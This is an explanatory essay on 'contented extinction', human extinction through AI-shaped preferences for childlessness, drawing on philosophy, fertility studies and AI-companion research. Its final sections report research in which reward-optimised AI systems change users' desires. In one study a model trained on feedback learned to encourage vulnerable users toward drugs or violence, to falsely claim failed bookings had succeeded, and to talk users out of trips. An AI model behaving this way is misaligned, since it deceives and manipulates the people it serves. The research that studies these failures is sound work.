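# Contented human extinction through preferences shaped by advanced AI

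## What is contented extinction, and where does the question come from?

Contented extinction is the end of humanity through childlessness that the people living at the time accept or want. People live out their lives and, without being forced to, have few children or none, so the population shrinks until the last person dies of old age. Whether such an ending would be bad is mainly a question for moral philosophy. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick raised it in 1874 in *The Methods of Ethics*. He saw nothing obviously wrong in one person's celibacy, but held that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". For most of the time since, philosophers have used the case to test their theories without expecting it to happen.

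Falling birth rates have made contented extinction less remote. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde told the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that 2023 was probably the first year in which world fertility fell below the level needed to replace each generation. AI adds a possible cause, since a system that entertains, advises and keeps people company might also change what they want. Philosophers have imagined extreme forms of this influence. In 2017, Thomas Metzinger described a benevolent superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that judges non-existence to be in everyone's interest. Émile Torres, who writes on the ethics of human extinction, imagines one that persuades everyone that birth is always a harm, so people stop having children and the species dies out over 120 years. Torres calls this path unlikely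 but not impossible.

### The conditions and the variants

Human extinction counts as contented extinction if it meets three conditions. Births stay below replacement, roughly 2.1 children per woman, without killing or force. People alive at the time accept or want this. AI has shaped their attitude, whether or not anyone meant it to.

Several familiar cases meet some of the conditions for contented extinction but not all. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humanity has become infertile, but most people despair rather than accept it. A government that sterilised its citizens would be using force, even if they later accepted the policy. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", would bring about a peaceful and welcome extinction if everybody joined, but through ordinary human persuasion rather than AI. The condition about AI is broad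 enough to cover both a superintelligence that persuades people with sound arguments and a companion app whose makers only wanted customers to keep talking. Humanity can also die out while some people still have children, if too few do so for too long.

People can be content with human extinction in different ways. In a welcomed ending, they want humanity to end, as in the imaginary world that Vinding (2022) describes, where everyone prefers extinction and thinks it morally best. In an accepted ending, they want childless lives for their own reasons and do not mind the result. In an unnoticed ending, each person decides whether to have children and no one forms a view about the species. This is a borderline case, because people cannot accept an outcome they have never considered. The ending would be unlikely to stay unnoticed, since people in the final centuries would live among empty cities,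 but the population could fall a long way before anyone thought it was heading for extinction. A post by Michael Aird for Convergence Analysis makes the general point that humanity could lose its future slowly, without any single event that people at the time would call a catastrophe.

People in a welcomed ending want extinction, whereas people in an accepted ending get it as a side effect of something else they want. The argument that extinction is good because people desire it is therefore much weaker for an accepted ending.

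Four routes could lead to any of these. AI companions could replace partners, so that fewer couples form and have children. Life in games and virtual worlds could become so absorbing that raising a child seems a poor use of time. People could upload themselves, copying or transferring their minds into computers, and leave no biological descendants. Or a government, a company or an AI system could engineer people's preferences directly, for instance by weakening their wish for children.

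It is unclear whether uploading would end humanity. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that the word is less clear than it seems, and that whether we ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what we mean by "humanity". If uploaded minds count as human, uploading changes people's bodies without making humanity extinct.

### How long it would take

If births stopped, the last people would die after about 120 years, roughly the longest human lifespan on record. Extinction through low fertility would take far longer. If women had one child each on average, each generation would be half the size of the last. After *n* generations, a population of 8 billion would shrink to 8 billion ÷ 2ⁿ, which drops below one person when *n* reaches 33. Those 33 generations would take a little over 800 years at 25 years each, or close to a thousand at 30 years each.

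The economist Robin Hanson did a similar calculation in *16 Fertility Scenarios*, starting from a peak of 10 billion people and using 25-year generations. His results, quoted in the blog post *Declining fertility rates* (2023), are 830 years at one child per woman and 1,660 years at 1.4, roughly the current average in rich countries. The larger figure seems to come from treating two generations at 1.4 as one halving (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). A direct calculation gives a slightly lower figure of about 1,610 years.

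Counting down to the last person overstates how long humanity would stay safe. Estimates of the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to persist range from about 150 people to 40,000. If the population halves every generation, 8 billion people fall below 40,000 in the eighteenth generation and below 150 in the twenty-sixth. The danger could come even earlier, since a small population is vulnerable to threats that a larger one could survive, as Spears and Geruso (2023) argue in *With a Whimper*. The summary of their chapter in *depopulation and longtermism* describes a decline to a few hundred million people within a few centuries. Five halvings would reduce 8 billion people to 250 million.

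Dean Spears, an economic demographer, said in Hear This Idea's *Dean Spears on the Case for People* that global depopulation is now the most likely future, though depopulation is far short of extinction. Chappell (2025), in *debate depopulation matters*, calls below-replacement fertility "perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk around". He cites an estimate from Spears and Geruso's book *After the Spike* that about 120 billion births have already happened and that, on the present course, there will be fewer than 150 billion in total, so four-fifths of all human births would already be in the past. Hanson thinks extinction is unlikely, despite his arithmetic.

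The main reason to doubt the slow path is that it needs low fertility to continue for so long. One reply to Spears and Geruso, *how do longtermists respond to with a whimper depopulation*, objects that they project a very recent phenomenon to last many times longer than it has so far. It adds that housing and land, whose cost now limits family size, would become much cheaper as the population shrank. So each of some 33 generations would have to be content, despite growing up in conditions its grandparents never saw, and any of them could reverse the decline while enough people were left.

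Almost everyone in each generation would also have to be content. A commenter in the discussion *Below-replacement fertility is perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk around* points out that groups with high birth rates would come to dominate. A community of 400,000 that doubled every generation would pass 8 billion in the fifteenth, by which time a majority that halved every generation would be down to about 240,000. The reply there is that fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too, so nobody can be sure that any will stay above replacement. That is fair, but it shows only that high fertility might not last in these groups.

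Fashions and economic pressures change over a thousand years, and communities that keep to themselves can escape them. AI could matter most as a steadier cause, if it lasted and shaped the wishes of each new generation in every community. Whether any technology could do that for so long is speculation.

The fast path requires the consent of only one generation, but nearly everyone in it must agree, and there is little time to reconsider. About fifty years after the last birth, the youngest women alive would be past childbearing age, and humanity could then be restarted only with stored eggs or embryos and artificial wombs.

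### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes between going extinct, the process by which humanity disappears, and being extinct, the state that follows. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead, since a person may fear the pain of dying but not being dead, or may fear both. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct is bad to the extent that it causes suffering or cuts lives short against people's will. People disagree about whether being extinct also matters, and Torres sorts their views into three groups.

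On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. Torres illustrates this with two worlds, one of 11 billion people and one of 10 billion. A catastrophe kills exactly 10 billion people in each, so humanity survives only in the first. An equivalence theorist judges the two catastrophes equally bad, because the same number of people die in the same way and nobody is left in the second world to suffer from humanity's absence. Jan Narveson, who defended a view of this kind in 1967, concluded that there is no duty to keep the species going. Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that no one could reasonably reject. If a principle permitting extinction had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of existing people, none of them would have grounds to reject it.

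Further-loss theorists think being extinct is bad in its own right. Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument in 1984, when he compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war destroys everything that might have come later. Theorists differ on what exactly is lost. Some point to the happy lives that nobody will live, others to science and art, to projects that take many generations, or to the disappearance of perhaps the only beings in the universe that can act for moral reasons. All of these losses would be just as great if extinction came about gently.

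Pro-extinctionists think it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to continue. Some are pessimistic about life itself, and some are concerned about the damage people do to other species. Most reject violence. David Benatar, the best-known living defender of the idea that it is wrong to have children, distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and approves only of the latter. Pro-extinctionists can also think extinction would be better without thinking it would be good. Simon Knutsson, for example, holds that an empty world is the best possible world but would not call it good.

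Contented extinction divides these camps, whereas nearly all of them would condemn a war or plague that killed everyone. If nobody suffers and nobody's life is cut short, an equivalence theorist has no objection, a further-loss theorist may see the greatest possible loss, and a pro-extinctionist welcomes the extinction.

The equivalence theorist's approval has conditions, however. Torres, who leans towards equivalence views but has some sympathy for the others, grants it to a superintelligence that persuades people without coercion and "through genuinely good philosophical arguments". A product that dulled the wish for children without offering any argument would not meet these conditions. The last generations might also suffer, with nobody to look after them in old age and few people left to talk to. Benatar therefore considers a "phased extinction", in which people would have some children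 to spare the final generation the worst of this. Vinding avoids the problem by stipulating that robots without feelings look after the old.

### A place among existential catastrophes

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He classifies such catastrophes by the kind of future in which humanity gets stuck: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia).

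Ord then divides the dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a toy example of a society whose members must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the rules but follows them out of fear of the others. In an enforced dystopia, a few people want the system and impose it on everyone else, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they have. Ord's examples include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion and a world whose people deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel, without realising that it is less valuable.

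In this scheme, contented extinction belongs under extinction because it ends in a world without humans, but people reach it as they would reach a desired dystopia, by getting what they want. The uploading route may not end in extinction, because it closely matches Ord's example of the machines if the uploads feel nothing.

Contented extinction doesn't fit some generalisations about catastrophes. According to *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, extinction would "of course" involve a huge amount of death, whereas people in a desired dystopia might not recognise it as a catastrophe, since it need not bring any sudden rise in deaths. In a contented extinction everyone dies, but at the usual age and the usual rate. Hanson expects a shrinking population to bring innovation to a halt, so the economy would probably suffer, but no single year need stand out as disastrous.

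Whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense depends on what humanity's potential is worth and to whom. Someone who doesn't value future lives for their own sake may deny that much has been lost.

### What makes a life go well, and whose lives count

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare (what makes a life good for the person living it) into three kinds. Hedonists say that pleasure and the absence of pain make a life good. In their view, if a man is happier with an AI companion than he would have been with a wife and children, his life is better, however he came to prefer the companion.

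Desire theorists say a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Many of them count only the desires people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Without that restriction, changing people's desires to fit what they already have is as good for them as giving them what they wanted before. If only informed desires count, much depends on whether people would still want to be childless once they fully understood where that desire came from.

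Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and perhaps raising children, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, someone can be pleased with their life and still be wrong about how well it is going.

A theory of welfare does not settle whether it matters that people exist at all. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, and the welfare of people who exist only because of the choice counts in full. A history that ends after one generation of ten billion happy people is therefore far worse than one with a thousand such generations, even if the first generation is equally happy in both. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Not creating happy people is then no loss, because people who never exist cannot be worse off.

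The two choices are independent. A hedonist who takes the total view can agree that the last generation had very good lives and still think it bad that no one lives after them. An objective-list theorist who takes a person-affecting view can be untroubled by the absence of later generations but worry that the last one missed much of what makes a life good, even though its members felt they lacked nothing.

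## Do AI companions and digital entertainment lead people to have fewer children?

AI companions and absorbing digital worlds, two of the routes to contented extinction, would reduce births in the same way. A device or companion takes up time that people used to spend with each other. It also provides some of what a partner would, such as conversation, comfort and sexual excitement. People who get these things easily may expect more of a human partner or stop looking for one. When some people stop looking, the rest have fewer potential partners to choose from, so fewer couples form and fewer children are born.

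Any step in this chain could fail. People might give up television rather than time with friends, and a companion might give a shy person the confidence to date. Births can also fall for other reasons, such as couples using contraception more reliably. The best evidence on births comes from studies of smartphones, which spread long before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation. Research on AI companions mostly concerns the earlier steps.

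### The iPhone and American births

From 1980 to 2007, American women aged 15 to 44 had 65 to 70 births per 1,000 women each year. By 2024 the figure had fallen to 54. Many observers at first blamed the recession that began around 2008, but births kept falling through the recovery. Myers and Hooper tested whether smartphones were part of the cause in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (2026).

From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only with a contract from the phone company AT&T, whose mobile network covered, for example, all of South Dakota but none of Montana. Myers and Hooper used this uneven coverage to compare 914 counties where the network reached more than 90 per cent of people with 1,399 where it reached fewer than 10 per cent. Teenage births fell by 26.0 per cent in the covered counties and by 13.8 per cent in the others.

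The iPhone may not explain that whole gap, because the covered counties were much more urban, and city births might have fallen faster anyway. Myers and Hooper corrected for this in two ways. One method, entropy balancing, gives more weight to uncovered counties that resemble the covered ones in race, politics and urban population. By this method, iPhone access cut births by 4.5 per cent at ages 15–19 and 3.2 per cent at ages 20–24. The other, synthetic difference-in-differences, gives more weight to uncovered counties where births had moved in parallel with those in covered counties before 2007. By this method, the cuts were 8.0 and 6.6 per cent. Most estimates for older women are smaller. Overall, the iPhone would explain 33 to 52 per cent of the fall in births from 2007 to 2011.

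The rival networks Verizon and Sprint did not sell the iPhone until 2011, and counties with good coverage from either company had no unusual fall in births to young women in 2008 and 2009. Teenage births there did fall in 2011, after both companies had started selling Android smartphones. If coverage were simply better in places where births were going to fall anyway, these counties should have had an unusual fall in 2008 and 2009 too.

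There are still reasons for doubt. The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed. Few uncovered counties resemble cities, so entropy balancing gives heavy weight to a handful of them, and the 1,399 comparison counties provide only as much information as 77 equally weighted ones. With that method, births to young women were already falling faster in covered counties in 2006, a year before the iPhone went on sale. When Myers and Hooper repeated the analysis as if the phone had launched in 2006, they found a drop of about 4 per cent at ages 20–24. They trust their other method more because it accounts for the earlier decline, though it also gives the larger effect. They found no effect among Black women, which is hard to explain if phones changed young people's behaviour generally.

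The implied effect on each couple is also very large. In 2011 about one in eight Americans aged 20–24 owned an iPhone. If people paired up at random, about 27 per cent of possible couples in covered counties would have included an owner. Births among those couples would have to be 14 to 37 per cent lower to produce the fall across the whole county. For teenagers, they would have to be 40 to 56 per cent lower. Myers and Hooper note that a phone can affect people who don't own one, for instance by leading their friends to hold fewer parties. Without a large effect of that kind, it is hard to believe that an early iPhone halved births among teenage couples who had one, so the lower estimates seem safer.

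### Evidence from other countries and from 4G coverage

In *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, the economists Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) compared teenage births in 128 countries before and after smartphones arrived. They dated the arrival to the first year when the iPhone was on sale and the country had at least 80 mobile subscriptions per 100 people. In 19 high-income countries, the typical yearly fall in the teenage birth rate grew from 2.2 to 6.9 per cent. Births to women over 25 showed almost no change once the economists had allowed for each country's overall trend.

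The pattern counts against explanations that apply only to America. It also counts against the recession as the cause, since Australia avoided a recession and its teenage births fell at about the same time. But smartphones reached almost all high-income countries in 2007 or 2008, so any other change that spread around the world in those years would fit the timing just as well.

To get better evidence of causation, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo compared American counties by how rugged their land is. Hills make it more expensive to lay cables and build phone towers, so rugged counties tend to have worse coverage. If ruggedness affects teenage births only through internet access, the difference in births between rugged and flat counties can be used to measure the effect of access. On this assumption, the fall in a county's teenage birth rate between 2003 and 2018 was about 9.8 percentage points larger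 with 10 percentage points more 4G coverage.

The assumption is open to question because rugged counties are also poorer, and poverty can affect births regardless of phone use. The economists leave income out of the calculation because they argue that internet access itself raises incomes. When they include income, the estimated effect of 4G shrinks by about 65 per cent.

They also followed the same counties from year to year, which removes any fixed differences between hilly and flat places. In this analysis, a rise of 10 percentage points in 4G coverage was associated with a fall in teenage births of only 0.07 per cent over four years. This small effect disappeared when they allowed urban and rural counties to follow separate trends. They attribute this to 4G reaching cities before the countryside, which leaves little variation once those trends are removed. That may be right, but the case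 for 4G then depends on the comparison between hilly and flat places. The result for home broadband holds when separate trends are allowed, but it accounts for only 4 or 5 per cent of the fall in teenage births.

A parallel study of England and Wales gives some support. Conceptions among under-18s fell by 1.3 per cent a year before 2007 and by 8.9 per cent a year afterwards, while the health service offered free contraception throughout. In *Pocket-sized population threat* (2026), the university describes the research as an early-stage study.

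Phones probably lowered births among young people, but nobody knows by how much. For American teenagers, the estimates range from about a twentieth of the decline in births, in the year-by-year broadband figures, to nearly a third, in the higher of the two iPhone figures. The estimates cover different periods and technologies, so the true share could fall outside this range.

### What the phones replaced

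Hudson and Moscoso Boedo explain the fall with a model in which each teenager chooses between meeting friends in person and being on the phone. Both are worth more when more friends do the same. Let *m* be the share of friends who are on their phones. Meeting in person is worth α(1 − *m*) + θ, where α is the value of having everyone there and θ is the teenager's own taste for company. Being on the phone is worth β + δ*m* − *p*, where β is the value of the device itself, δ is the value of having everyone else on it and *p* is the price. A teenager chooses the phone when

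θ ≤ β − *p* − α + (δ + α)*m*.

The right-hand side grows as *m* grows, so every teenager who switches gives the others more reason to switch. If these effects are strong enough, a steady fall in price can lead to a sudden collapse in face-to-face meetings. In the model, conceptions happen only when people meet in person, so conceptions fall in proportion to meetings.

Once teenagers have replaced meeting in person with using their phones, the change is hard to undo, because a teenager who gives up the phone finds nobody to meet. Some teenagers may choose the phone even though they would be happier if everyone still met in person. Their choice reflects what they prefer given what everyone else is doing, so it is weak evidence that they are content with the result.

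In *Wide and Shallow*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) argue that digital technology favours many shallow relationships over deep ones that take time in person. In their model, this affects who forms a couple, who divorces and who has children.

Time diaries only partly support the idea that screens replaced time with friends. Between 2003 and 2019, the time American teenagers aged 15–19 spent socialising in person fell from 68 minutes a day to 38, while their leisure time on computers rose from 22 minutes to 96. But their television time fell from 152 minutes to 72, slightly more than their computer time rose, so much of the new screen time may have replaced television rather than friends. Using AT&T's coverage, Myers and Hooper estimated that the iPhone cut teenagers' time with friends by about a fifth, but their sample was too small to rule out no effect.

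It is also unclear whether teenagers were having less sex. In the National Survey of Family Growth, a large government survey, the share of women aged 15–19 who had had sex in the past month barely changed, from 24 per cent in 2002 to 25 per cent in 2017–2019. The share who had used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84 to 94 per cent. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo rely instead on a survey of high-school students, in which the share who were sexually active fell from 35.0 per cent in 2007 to 27.4 per cent in 2019. Myers and Hooper distrust that survey, partly because fewer and fewer schools take part.

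If the government survey is right, better contraception explains more of the fall in teenage births than less sex does. Phones may have helped by making information easier to find, but that is different from replacing a partner. Replacement is more plausible for women aged 25–29, since the share who had had sex in the past month fell from 75 to 61 per cent in the same survey. Pornography use also rose among adults over 25, though nobody has shown that it caused this decline in sex. The theory that screens lead to fewer couples therefore fits best at ages where births have fallen less.

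### AI companions and the search for a partner

An AI companion could replace more of what a partner provides than a phone could in 2007, because it answers back, remembers and says that it loves the user. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites several surveys of how common AI romance is. In one survey of Americans aged 18 to 30, 15 per cent of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. These users had human partners, so an AI companion doesn't always replace one. In a 2025 survey, about one in five high-school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. That figure overstates how many students have had such a relationship, since many students may know the same person.

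*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) reports that Replika, an app designed for companionship, had more than 30 million registered users by August 2024. This is the company's own figure, and it is hard to interpret because some of those people may have tried the app once and never returned.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,506 of the most popular posts on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. In about 12 per cent of the posts, the writers reported less loneliness. A quarter of the posts described a clear overall benefit to the writer's life, and 3 per cent described overall harm. Writers acknowledged emotional dependence in 9.5 per cent of the posts and mentioned avoiding real relationships in 4.3 per cent. More of the relationships began by accident, while someone was using a chatbot for another purpose, than through a deliberate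 search for a companion.

These figures describe what people chose to post on a supportive forum. Someone who tried an AI partner and disliked it would have little reason to join, and the most popular posts may not be typical even of members. A second language model, given the same sorting task, agreed only moderately with the first. The researchers also report that 72 per cent of users were single. This could mean AI partners keep people single, or single people are more likely to want them. If most users would have been single anyway, AI partners could make them happier with little effect on births.

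Chen and Hiniker's interviews show how both can happen. They spoke to 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared moments from their chats. Many had turned to a companion because they were lonely or had little family support. One woman called her companion "a trial run" for human relationships and said it had given her the confidence to make friends when she started college. Another, whose former boyfriend had never listened to her, decided after using a chatbot that she wanted a partner who did.

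Higher expectations of this sort might delay a relationship but make it better. Other participants had come to expect more than any person could meet. One man treated the chatbot Grok as an ideal, and the faults of the people he met stood out in comparison. Another wanted a future partner to be more obedient, because the companion he had designed accepted him unconditionally. A woman with a boyfriend said she had become less interested in talking to him, but did not think this was a big problem.

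One participant told her AI companion that she was pregnant, and they acted out medical check-ups and shopping for baby clothes. A companion might satisfy some of the wish for a child as well as the wish for a partner. Yet she also thought she could accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family, because she had already experienced an ideal relationship with the AI. If she did, the companion would have replaced romantic love without preventing marriage or, perhaps, children.

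Not all of the participants were content either. Several compared the relationship to a drug or an addiction, and some felt guilty or ashamed. A man who had used a companion to cope with exams wished he had never needed it. Seven of the 16 had broken up with their companions, but five later went back. One who returned after a year said he would need AI companions less if he had a partner or a busier social life, which suggests that the companion was making up for something he still wanted.

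Sixteen volunteers cannot show how common these reactions are, and there was no comparison group. Neither the interviews nor the Reddit analysis measured births or tracked whether people later found a partner. A convincing test would compare similar people with and without access to AI companions over many years. The iPhone allowed a rough version of this comparison because AT&T's network reached some places before others, but anyone with an internet connection can now use a chatbot.

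### How far the evidence reaches

Even the largest estimates are of a modest fall in births. The synthetic difference-in-differences estimate is that the iPhone reduced births by 4.8 per cent across women of all childbearing ages. If births fell by that much in a population of 8 billion that was exactly replacing itself, and nothing else changed, the population would take about 460 generations, or more than 11,000 years, to die out. The estimate covers only the first few years of one device, when most people did not own it, so later technology could have a much larger effect, but this is a guess that cannot be tested with the birth data.

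Some of the missing births may also come later. American women born in 1990 had an average of 1.62 children by age 33. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo calculate that at 2023 birth rates these women would have about 0.38 more, for a total of 2.0. That is below the 2.16 of women born in 1975 but only slightly below replacement level. Women who had smartphones from early adolescence may end up with fewer, but most of them are still young enough to have children.

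The decline has been sharpest among young women and in unintended births. A seventeen-year-old who avoids an unwanted pregnancy may still hope to have children at thirty. Contented extinction would require people to lose that hope or give it up without minding, and none of the smartphone studies measured whether people had done either.

The studies' findings on happiness are discouraging. The share of Americans aged 20–24 with symptoms of serious psychological distress rose from 2.6 per cent in 2007 to 7.4 per cent in 2024, though many things changed over those years. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also used the ruggedness of the land to estimate the effect of 4G on teenage suicide. They found that a 10-percentage-point increase in coverage was associated with roughly 3 to 4 more suicides a year per 100,000 teenagers, compared with an average of 13.9. This estimate has the same weaknesses as the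 one for births, and they had to infer many counties' suicide figures because official statistics withhold small numbers. If the estimate is right, the change that lowered teenage births also made some young people desperately unhappy, so a decline caused by it would not be contented.

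## How can an AI system change what people want?

To make people content without children, a technology must either give them something they value as much or change what they value. An AI system could do this in four ways.

An AI system could give people a new way to satisfy a desire they already have, as when a lonely person gets company from a chatbot. It could create a habit or taste, so that someone who tries an AI companion out of curiosity comes to want it every evening. It could persuade people, with good or bad arguments, that a childless life is better. Or someone could use it to alter desires directly, with a drug or brain implant that weakens the wish for children without giving the person any new experience or reason.

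The first three methods are already in use to some degree, and a companion app can combine them. Direct alteration is hypothetical. Some medicines affect appetite or sex drive, but no established treatment removes the wish for children. Whether a choice shaped by any of these methods would be fully voluntary depends on what voluntary choice requires.

AI can reduce human contact by serving an existing desire, even if nobody wants less contact. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group reported seeing more people in person. When asked how their social lives had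 changed, participants in the two-week group mentioned turning to other people for help that an AI would otherwise have given in about 8 per cent of answers. These users still wanted company, but AI had removed their need to ask people for help. The effect was small, however, and participants described little or no change in 42 per cent of answers. They also knew how long they had given up AI for, which could have affected what they reported.

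### When changing the user scores higher than serving them

An AI system could change people's desires without anyone designing it to. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a mathematical model in which people's desires can change. Engineers usually assume that desires stay fixed when they train an AI system to maximise a reward, a number that measures how well the system is doing.

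Their model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts, ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*⟩. *S* is the set of states the world can be in, *A* is the set of actions open to the AI, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how the person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The reward *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives when action *a*ₜ takes the world from *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁. *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ) is the probability that the world and the person will be in states *s*ₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁ at the next step, given their current states and the AI's action. Because *T* depends on *a*ₜ, the AI's current action affects how the person will judge its later actions.

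In one example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob scores conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores them at +100. Suppose leaving him alone always scores 0. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at each of ten steps, the total score depends on which of his preferences count.

| Preferences that count | Total the AI maximises | Score for ten showings |
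|---|---|---|
| Initial | Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ₀) | −1,000 |
| Current | Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θₜ) | 800 |
| Final | Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; θ₁₀) | 1,000 |

If Bob's initial preferences count, the AI does best by leaving him alone. If his current preferences count, converting him loses the AI 100 at the first step and gains it 100 at each of the other nine, so it does better by converting him as long as there are at least three steps. If his final preferences count, the AI does better by converting him even if there is only one step.

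Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble the two standards that reward conversion. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks is close to the current-preference standard, since a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Many chatbots learn from people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to the final-preference standard because the answer has already affected the person rating it.

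Planning further ahead can make the problem worse. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. Suppose the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than any the system could achieve without it. Then a system judged by current preferences will always do best by changing the person, provided it plans far enough ahead.

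A companion app could fit this pattern. A user might want a husband and children. Helping her find them is slow and may fail, but the app can easily satisfy a wish for more conversation every day. If the app could replace the first wish with the second, it would score higher in the long run, even if nobody at the company intended this. Making the system plan only one step ahead would not reliably prevent such influence. Clickbait, for instance, gets attention immediately and loses the user's trust later, so it scores better when the system ignores later effects.

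Judging by initial preferences also has problems. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would do best by keeping him one and winning him back if he changed his mind. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became. A generation that grew up with AI companions might also have no initial preferences that AI had not already shaped.

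Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either rewards influence that people might object to or makes the system too cautious to be much use. One of the cautious standards lets the AI act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Under this standard, the AI would do nothing in Bob's case. The same numbers could describe a pupil who dislikes reading until a tutor gets her started, so they are not enough to show that influencing Bob is wrong. Which version of a person should judge the outcome depends on what makes a life go well.

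### What a model learned by pleasing simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether language models would learn to manipulate people to get their approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even at the time, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

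In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and approved when it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. In another, users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking for the first time, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. When only 2 per cent of the therapy users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while behaving well with everyone else.

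The booking setting comes closest to the problem in Carroll's model. Users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, and they gave bad ratings when the language model reported the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered these false claims out of the training data, it learned to discourage users from making the trip, since a user who no longer wants to travel has no reason to complain about a missing ticket. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

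These results show that ordinary training can produce such strategies without anyone asking for them. The strategies might not work on people, because the researchers used simulated users and instructed them to reward bad behaviour. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, which is too short to show whether a desire had changed permanently.

### Wanting more and liking less

Experiments with real people have tested the narrower question of whether weeks of conversation with an AI make people want more of it. Psychologists distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. If AI companions had this effect, their users might choose them over other people without being content.

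For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of the same language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Replies from the warm versions included jokes, expressions of emotion and of interest in the user, and claims to have had personal experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

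In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cold versions more. But people were on average 6 points sadder when conversations with a warm version ended, and this gap, a sign of attachment, grew over the month. They were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. A second group of 1,506 people, who had only one conversation, showed no such increase a month later, so repetition seems to matter.

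This is the best evidence that an AI system can create a desire for more of itself. But the effects were modest, and sadness rose with the cold versions too, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues also report that 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That is below the 28 per cent expected if the two trends were unrelated, since by their own numbers about 68 per cent of people wanted the AI more over time and 41 per cent liked it less. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version rather than a cold one, about one more came to show both trends. When people talked to a warm version about emotional topics, rather than to a cold one about politics, there was one more for every 11.

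Using a warm version of the AI for a month made no measurable difference to people's mood, loneliness or social connections. The new desire therefore brought no lasting benefit, but it did not noticeably weaken people's ties to friends and family either.

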